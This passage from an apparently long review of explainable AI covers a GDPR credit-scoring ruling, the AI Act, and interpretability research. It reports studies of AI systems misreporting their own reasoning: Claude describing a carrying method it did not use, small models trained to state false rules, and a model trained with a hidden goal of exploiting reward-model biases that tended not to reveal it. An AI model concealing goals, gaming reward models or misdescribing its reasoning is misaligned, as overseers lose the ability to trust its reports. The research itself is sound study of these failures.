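| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator also improved participants' scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP values. This suggests that they learned to read the explanations better, and didn't just choose "cannot tell" more often because the chatbots had repeatedly told them what an explanation couldn't show. But people with the Navigator still missed more than a third of the limits.

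The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, even though people given only the SHAP values missed most of the limits of those values.

The study measured whether people understood an explanation, which is a step towards predicting what the model will do, but not whether they made better decisions. The online experiment had no group using the simpler chatbot from the interviews, so the evidence that choosing the right explanation isn't enough comes from only nine people.

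### More than a way to present an explanation

Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers wrongly treat conversation as a way of delivering a finished explanation. In their view, the conversation's timing, tone and history are part of what makes an explanation work. They support this with scenarios rather than an experiment. In one, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it is worried about her. It replies with accurate figures for her fatigue, blood pressure and use of medication. She reads the reply twice but doesn't mention it to her doctor.

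The Navigator study gives this argument some support, since people were helped by a reply to the mistake they were making at that moment. But He and colleagues' results suggest that a smoother conversation can also make people less critical. Mathur and Desai recognise this danger in another scenario, where a travel assistant tells a man that it chose a destination because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The explanation fits what he said earlier, but he can't tell whether those preferences affected the choice or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. They nevertheless suggest that researchers also study qualities such as likeability and empathy. These would show how people feel about a conversation, but a study that measured only these would miss over-reliance.

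TalkToModel, EMCEE, the loan assistants and the Explanation Navigator explain a model's reactions to its inputs. Their trials therefore test the conversational part of Broad-XAI but not its higher levels.

The four systems also take their content from IML methods, so an explanation that is unfaithful to the model remains unfaithful when a chatbot puts it into words. Even correct SHAP scores would not tell the imaginary loan applicant what to change, even if a chatbot presented them kindly. TalkToModel and the loan assistants can identify such changes by rerunning the model with different facts, if the applicant knows to ask and the system interprets the question correctly.

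## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by another firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know why she had been rated this way. Her case went through a data protection authority, two Austrian courts and Vienna's city council before the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what explanation the firm had to give her.

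Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a purely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases they can also ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Although the phone company had refused the contract, CK directed her claim at the firm that scored her. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court had held that a score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily.

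Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued it did not have to say more, because its method was a trade secret. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this answer how the firm had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the firm disclosed nothing further. CK asked the city council to enforce the decision. The council replied that the firm had already done enough, so she sued again in Vienna's Administrative Court.

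The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the scoring behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

### What the expert wanted CK to receive

The Vienna court had to decide exactly what the firm should hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

1. the personal data used to score CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex
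2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value the firm gave her for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the limits of an age band

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the other information.

The real formula is secret, but an invented one shows what these items would do for her. Suppose the firm gives each of three facts a value out of 100, combines them into a weighted average, and requires a total of 50. CK's points depend on the weights:

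| Fact | CK's value | Points with equal weights | Points with weights of 10%, 80% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 26.7 | 8.0 |
| Address | 30 | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| Years at this address | 85 | 28.3 | 8.5 |
| Total | | 65.0 | 40.5 |

With equal weights, CK passes comfortably. If the firm actually gave her address a weight of 80%, she fails on the same data. A mismatch like the one in Vienna could arise this way, or because the firm used different data for the two scores.

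With all four items, CK could work out her total, just as a seller could with the house-price formula. But a correct calculation would not prove that the firm had used this formula to produce the score it sent to the phone company. The list of other scores was meant to provide evidence of that, because a false formula would probably not reproduce them.

### What the Court decided

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to obtain, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used that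 data.

These requirements follow from the purpose of the right, since people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It also cited official guidelines under which companies need not always disclose the full algorithm.

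Instead, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind.

The Court also held that CK can demand the profile that led to the refusal, as part of her personal data, if Dun & Bradstreet never gave it to her. If the actual result differed from the one she received, the firm has to explain the difference and how it reached the actual result. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation here. A clear account of equal weighting would not satisfy the Court if the firm had used other weights to rate CK for the phone company.

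It is less certain whether CK can check this for herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The Court answered by describing what the firm must explain, but did not expressly give her a right to proof.

A judge or a data protection authority can check, however. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would include the list of scores if it identified anyone. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because each case has to be weighed separately and a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

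The Court interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the Vienna court must determine what CK should receive. The Court's interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

### How the methods measure up

None of the usual outputs of IML meets the whole standard automatically. The table applies each of them to the invented formula that weights address heavily. The SHAP values are based on an assumed average customer who gets 60 for every fact, and therefore 60 in total.

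| Explanation | What CK would receive | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.1 × age value + 0.8 × address value + 0.1 × years value | How the firm turns her address into a value of 30 |
| Readable model | The formula plus the table of values for every age band, district and length of stay | Why the firm chose these values and weights |
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | Age +2, address −24, years +2.5 | The pass mark, and what would have changed the result |
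| Counterfactual | "With an address value of 42 instead of 30, you would have passed" | The other facts used, and their weights |

The formula here is short enough that CK could probably follow it. The Court's objection would apply fully to a neural network, because its weights could fill a book and she would learn nothing from them.

A readable model comes closest to the standard. It contains all the data and the whole procedure, and CK could test it on her own record, much as a defence lawyer could test a Florida rule list. But a scorecard with fifty factors would still need a summary, and a firm that sells scores has a commercial reason to object to publishing the whole card. The ruling does not require the firm to use or publish such a model.

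From SHAP values, CK could learn which data affected the decision and that her address was what counted against her. But values from the wrong model would look just as convincing. With equal weights, they would be +6.7 for age, −10 for address and +8.3 for years. CK could add up either set and get the right total for that model, but she couldn't tell from the numbers which model had decided her case.

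The counterfactual is the easiest to understand, and the Court's suggestion supports using it. It would also have exposed the mismatch, since an applicant with 65 points doesn't need a better address to reach 50. But it includes only one of the three facts, and the Court requires that CK be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The firm would need to add a list of the data, and preferably an explanation card that states how far the counterfactual holds.

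The ruling leaves room for the firm to disclose different things to CK and to the Vienna court. CK could receive the list of data and one or two counterfactuals, while the court received the formula and checked that what she was given came from it. This would protect the firm's secret and still stop it from describing to her a model it had not used. But somebody would have to go to court or persuade an authority to investigate, and few people would do that over 10 euros a month.

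### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

This right is broader than the GDPR's in that the decision need not be fully automated. It would cover a bank employee who reads a score and then refuses a loan, and the bank would have to explain more than the score. It is narrower in other ways. It applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and education, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A business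 manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry also notes that Article 86 does not specify what information companies have to provide.

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July and postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. It does not affect the right to an explanation, which is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows.

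Article 86 has no practical effect yet, because Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, has been postponed. The European Commission told national officials in a December 2025 presentation that no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may formally apply but nobody has to obey it (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). The Commission was describing its own proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections. No court has to follow the Commission's reading, though it fits the text well. Someone refused by a bank in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

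Many people will be unable to use the right to an explanation even after December 2027. Under the amended Act, a system that was on the market or in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but a private company could keep an old model unchanged and stay outside Article 86 for years.

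Credit applicants face another obstacle, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that it therefore gives way to the Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles applicants to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That may go slightly too far, because a credit score can also decide whether somebody gets a contract that is not legally a loan, which may be the case with CK's phone contract.

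The GDPR remains the main protection for people in CK's position. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft law that would amend the GDPR.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application has to send an adverse-action notice that states the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to write that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

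For scored applications, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The result resembles a feature attribution without the numbers, and similarly, the imaginary loan applicant would learn that income and debt were the reasons, but not which of them to change. The lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

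A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more relevant to CK's problem. It generally requires a company that refuses someone because of a credit report to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. Such a notice would have let CK compare the score the company used with the one she had received.

Some countries require less. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to any information about a decision.

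### Describing a rule and justifying it

If Dun & Bradstreet truthfully told CK that her address counted for 80% of her score, she would probably reply that where she lives has nothing to do with whether she pays her bills.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) analyse this kind of reply in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. IML addresses the first problem. People usually judge whether a rule is fair by asking why it uses particular factors. When the only answer is a correlation in the data, a clearer description of the rule does not help them. Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives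 they considered.

For CK, such a record might show that people in her district had missed more payments than people elsewhere, which would explain why the firm uses addresses. No record of the firm's choices can settle whether it is fair to hold her neighbours' missed payments against her. But this record would show who decided to use addresses and why, so she would have someone to argue with.

Górski goes further and argues that the legal right to an explanation should include a justification. Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what reasons support it. Technical explanations describe how a system reached its decision, but Górski thinks that applicants need reasons that support the decision, based on legal and social norms, and calls a system that can supply them "justifiable AI". Without such reasons, a company can formally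 comply with the law by sending a list of weights that means nothing to the applicant.

The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender whose model relied mostly on addresses would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. The applicant needs the description of the rule to object that the lender fell short of this legal standard.

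That also shows why an explanation can be valuable even when the applicant can't use it to get approved. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan if they had been 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but the explanation could be very useful as evidence in a discrimination claim.

The ruling only partly supports Górski. The Court refers to the reasons that led to a decision and the principles behind it, and it ties the explanation to the right to contest the decision. It requires the firm to explain the principles it applied, but does not require it to defend them in the explanation. The demand for a defence comes later, when the person contests the decision.

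Replacing technical explanation with justification is also risky. Dun & Bradstreet could have written a persuasive defence of equal weighting. If it had used other weights to rate CK for the phone company, that defence would have justified a rule that had not decided her case. A justification is worth having only if it comes with a faithful description of the rule.

### Why people might be owed an explanation

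In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. To do so, they need to know the rules and the purposes the rules serve. They can then plan for a decision beforehand, and afterwards spot mistakes and hold someone responsible.

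CK's case fits both halves of Vredenburgh's account. She might want a phone contract from another company that buys scores from the same firm, and she can't prepare for that if she has been told that her credit standing is very good. She also can't object properly to the refusal, because she doesn't know whether the problem was the data, the formula or the phone company's use of the score. On Vredenburgh's account, a counterfactual alone may not be enough, because it could help CK to plan but would not tell her what the rule was for.

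In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. There are often other ways to achieve these goals, so a debate that starts from interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing how a model treats different groups, without knowing how it works inside.

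This seriously challenges the idea that CK needed an account of the model. Group comparisons can reveal unfairness that no single customer could see. An auditor could also have discovered the mismatch without interpreting the model, by running CK's record through the live system and comparing the result with the score she had received.

But that check would show only that the two scores differed. It would not show whether the firm had used other weights, other data or a different program, which is what the Court requires the firm to explain. Someone also needs a reason to check. CK had an unusual one, because her very good score plainly contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false score of 45, just below the pass mark, it would have matched the refusal and she would have had no reason to suspect an error. To detect that kind of mismatch, CK or a court would need an account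 of the model to compare with what it had done. Krishnan's argument is a good reason to have auditors as well as explanations, but an occasional audit does not replace an explanation to the person affected.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that it would be a double standard to demand much more detail from machines than from people, because human decision-makers are opaque too. We ask a judge for reasons, expressed in terms of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, rather than a description of what happened in their brain. We accept these reasons even though people are often wrong about their own motives.

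The ruling largely avoids this double standard. The Court rejected the step-by-step description and asked for a short explanation that CK could understand, which is roughly what she could expect from a bank clerk. But as with the lenders' credit models, any reasons that involve beliefs or aims have to come from the firm.

In some respects the Court asks for more than we usually get from people, and this case shows why. The reason given, "equal weighting", was short and easy to understand, like one a clerk might give. But if the Vienna court is right about the mismatch, the firm did not reach the result behind the refusal that way. A clerk's false reason may be impossible to catch because nobody can replay the decision, whereas with a program, a court can order the firm to produce the formula and the data and calculate the score again. The stricter standard is also more worthwhile for a program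 because the firm may use the same formula on thousands of other people.

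## A language model that misreports how it adds

Unlike the models in the earlier cases, a large language model can describe its own decisions. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked one such description against the computation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model had used a different method.

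Carrying the one gives the right answer, so nobody could have noticed the mismatch from the conversation alone. Dazeley and colleagues would classify Claude's explanation as reflective, a level they wanted to keep separate from an agent's learning, but the explanation came from the same trained network as the sum.

### How the researchers traced the sum

The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe in human terms the internal steps by which a neural network turns an input into an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

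1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features". Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The training penalises both errors in the imitation and the use of many features at once, so only about 235 are active for each word or piece of a word.
2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce enters the calculation as an unexplained remainder.
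3. They drop the minor features and group similar ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
4. They suppress a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for 36 + 59 had several parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another dealt only with the last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had looked up 6 + 9 in a memorised table. Together these paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversational version of the question and found that the model used the same features.

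Suppressing features in Claude mostly confirmed this. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and learned to add in a separate process that rewarded correct predictions. Nothing in training required its explanations to match how it adds.

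### What the tracing misses

An attribution graph is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies to it because the second network only approximates the first. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest imitation of a smaller model on prompts from ordinary text, and its most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. Adding the unexplained remainder to the imitation makes the outputs match for a single prompt, but the two networks may still reach the same answer in different ways. The suppression experiments are therefore essential, and they play the same role as the swapped markers in the X-ray study.

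The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another. In some prompts, the interesting computation happens there. When Claude chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because B was the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs cover only a fraction of the computation. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Addition was an unusually easy case, because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Before this check,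 they had mislabelled some features, including the one for 6 + 9.

*ADAG* (2026) describes a program that does some of this work automatically, grouping and labeling the features. It also notes that researchers have found very similar steps in Claude and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, when the models name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Both first retrieve Texas and then its capital.

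### Looking for plans and goals

The addition graph is a reactive explanation, since it traces an output back to an input without involving a goal. Mechanistic interpretability can also produce explanations that involve a goal, because a network may contain something that works like a plan.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, although they had expected it to find one only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted a word they had chosen as the planned rhyme in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found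 signs of planning in only about half of the poems, either because the model does not always plan or because their features did not capture it.

So there is evidence that the model chose its earlier words in order to reach "rabbit". That is a disposition explanation, and there was no such evidence for the imagined motives of the Uber car.

Researchers also studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured following every poem with a rhyme about that poem. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but features for the biases were active in every conversation. Suppressing these features cut the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

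A developer would like to run this kind of check on a new model before release. Lindsey and colleagues consider this use of their method promising but warn that it would very probably miss important computations. Finding nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that the model was safe. The planted goal was also easier to find than an unknown one would be, as were the planted faults in image classifiers.

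### When a model's own account is useful

Other studies are more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a language model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The first study, however, found no clear effect of size among commercial models.

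These results are compatible with the addition study, because an explanation can predict behaviour and still misdescribe the mechanism. Someone who believed that Claude carries the one would correctly expect it to answer 95, but would not expect it to answer 98 after researchers suppressed a feature for numbers ending in 6. A user may only need to predict the model's ordinary answers, while a developer who wants to know how it might fail needs to predict the effects of changes inside it.

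Predictive success also varies with what the model is describing. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested statements such as "I'm uncertain" and found that rewording the situation changed what models reported about their own state, even though that state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that self-explanations are hard to test because asking for one may alter the decision, and because the same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical question.

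Claude had already given the sum when it described how it added, but working written before an answer can be part of the computation. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's written working for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal steps. For the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of the calculation it claimed to have done, and when they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint.

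Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in a newer open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a column of the sum had a carry. But when Dalton tried to switch the carry on or off, the model seldom gave the answer the switch should have produced. One technique succeeded in 12.5% of cases at best, and another failed in all 64. Finding information inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

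The written working was more clearly useful. It raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over answering directly, and that version's working also helped the earlier versions. Dalton found no statistically significant increase in the gain since the first stage.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the one-word test on a newer Claude model. Other research supports the general idea that models split a sum into parts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for example, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. The original 2025 result shows that a correct-sounding self-report can be false, but we can't infer from it how often today's models misreport their methods.

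### A test with known rules

To judge whether looking inside a model is worth the effort, researchers need to compare it with asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Pando* by training a rule into each of 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each copy saw ten facts about a case and made a yes-or-no decision about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Its rule, a small decision tree, used only one to four of those facts.

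A third of the copies learned to state the true rule, a third to give no reasons, and a third to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. Two stronger language models then received ten of a copy's decisions, guessed its rule and predicted its decisions on 90 new cases. In some trials they also received the copy's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool.

| What the predictor received | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
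|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The column headings describe what the copies had learned to output. Copies in the first column were not trained to give reasons, and when prompted for reasons, they mostly gave none or gave made-up ones.

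When the reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were absent or false, relevance patching and gradients, both feature attribution methods, added about three to five percentage points. Circuit tracing, the approach behind the addition study, gave no reliable benefit.

The reason may be what the tools measure. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate states into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the decision used it.

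A formal result in the same paper explains why the comparison has to include the stated reasons. Let D be the ten decisions, V the stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the copy's decision on it. Adding the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X don't. If the stated reasons already give away the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A study that never asked the model for its reasons could credit a tool with finding something that a question would have revealed.

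In practice, an auditor doesn't know whether a model's reasons are true. This favors relevance patching, because its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point across the three groups. The gain is still modest, since every method scored between 57% and 61% on rules that used four facts. The advantage was larger with three decisions to work from instead of ten, when relevance patching led by about ten points where the reasons were absent or false.

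These were small models with simple rules, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that success here would carry over to real audits. Circuit tracing may also have done poorly partly because of how the predictor used it. Anthropic's researchers spent hours interpreting each graph and then tested it on the model, while the predictor got only the tool's output on ten cases.

### A theorem about complete faithfulness

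Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that the problem goes deeper than today's tools. They prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions:

- **The environment is complex.** They measure this by C(Y|X), the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right output Y from the input X.
- **The system performs well.** It gives the right output a high probability Q(Y|X), so −log Q(Y|X) is small. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits.
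- **The explanation is interpretable.** The theorem uses only a necessary condition, that the explanation *e* is short. Its length is |e| characters of up to L bits each.
- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program can calculate from it, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every possible output for that input.

On average over inputs and outputs, written E, they show that

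E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI system. The idea is that a completely faithful explanation supplies the probabilities of all the outputs, and a short code of about −log Q(Y|X) bits is then enough to pick out the right one. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces Y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

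Suppose the right output takes 8,000 bits to produce and the system's average score is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs nearly 7,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters at 7 bits each. A person can read that, but for an image or a long document the minimum could be many pages long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. The theorem allows such partial explanations, as well as a simpler substitute model that performs less well. It does not establish how good a nearly faithful explanation could be. Nobody can calculate C(Y|X) in general, so developers can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular task is complex enough to cause a problem.

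The inequality is a weak constraint for most of the decisions discussed so far. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so C(Y|X) is never much larger than the output itself. A loan refusal or the number 95 is very short, so the inequality sets no meaningful minimum length in these cases.

Suzuki and Wang's definition of faithfulness also covers what a system outputs, not why it does so. If a lender's model is certain to refuse an applicant, then by this definition "refused, with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation, although it tells the applicant nothing new. They note that their framework can treat a model's internal states as part of its output. The theorem would then apply more directly to mechanistic interpretability, where the states to explain are enormous. Their advice to plan for imperfect explanations is sensible, but the addition study and *Pando* give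 more direct reasons to follow it.

### The proposal to move beyond XAI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI performs badly in experiments and rests on paradoxes, and that trying to reform it could add to the confusion. They propose replacing it with "verification", in which qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain how the system works. Their proposal also includes firmer scientific foundations, systems designed for particular groups of users, and technical analysis of models that is not presented as an explanation of the world.

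Their target is narrower than the title suggests. They criticise post-hoc explanations that aim to win users' trust, but not readable models, and they accept that the tools help with debugging. Their position is close to that of Rudin, who argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. They build this argument into their definition of XAI, so every XAI explanation is by definition unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument has the same gap as Rudin's, because a counterfactual is a post-hoc explanation and can be exactly true of a black box.

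Some of their evidence points towards improving explanations rather than abandoning them. They cite a review of 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The explanations that helped people most adapted to the user through interaction, but few systems offered them.

Verification works well for 36 + 59 because anyone can check that the answer is 95, whatever the model did internally. It would have been less reliable for the pneumonia model because its records covered only hospital patients. Certifying that a credit score is accurate on average would not have shown CK which of her data led to the refusal.

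### Explaining agents that take many steps

Many language models now work as agents that search for information, call other programs and act on the results. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday and keep an aisle seat. The agent makes a dozen searches and bookings, and the customer ends up in a middle seat. If the agent dropped the seat request several steps earlier, attributing its last message to the words before it would not help much to explain the error.

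Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested a different approach. They collected complete records of agents' runs, known as traces, including runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing whether the task had succeeded and checked it for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or departing from the user's intent.

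The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the facts of the task. GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest. These figures are unreliable because they imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper's performance table lists 28 and 22. They also come from o4-mini, a 2025 model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

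Chaduvula and colleagues then used SHAP on the same labels and found that it could rank the faults by overall importance but could not locate the mistake in a particular run. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because they applied it to a separate model that predicted success from the six labels, not to the agent's own choices. Their practical conclusion is still sound, because a customer who asks about the seat needs to know where the run went wrong, and a trace can show the step at which the agent stopped asking for an aisle seat.

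A trace records what an agent did, not why. It may include the agent's written reasons, but these can be as wrong as Claude's account of carrying the one. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and flagging any mismatch. *TriEx* (2026) studied agents playing games against each other and found that their self-explanations became less faithful as decisions grew more complex. Self-explanations may therefore be less reliable on long tasks, where people most need them.

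Several projects try to connect the record of what an agent did with the causes of its behaviour. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) is a benchmark for tracing an agent's behaviour to earlier parts of its run, such as the user's instructions, a tool's output or something in memory. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reads an agent's internal states at every step to find where its reasoning starts to go wrong, which methods built for single prompts can't do. For users, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns the trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative, which an auditor can check against the report.

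Users do not need all of this for every task. Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argues that agents should explain their actions, uncertainty and coordination, but that users should choose when to see the explanations. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an agent had done what they wanted, whether they could undo its action, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A good trace would let users work out what had happened, but the airline customer would also want to know whether the aisle seat is still free.
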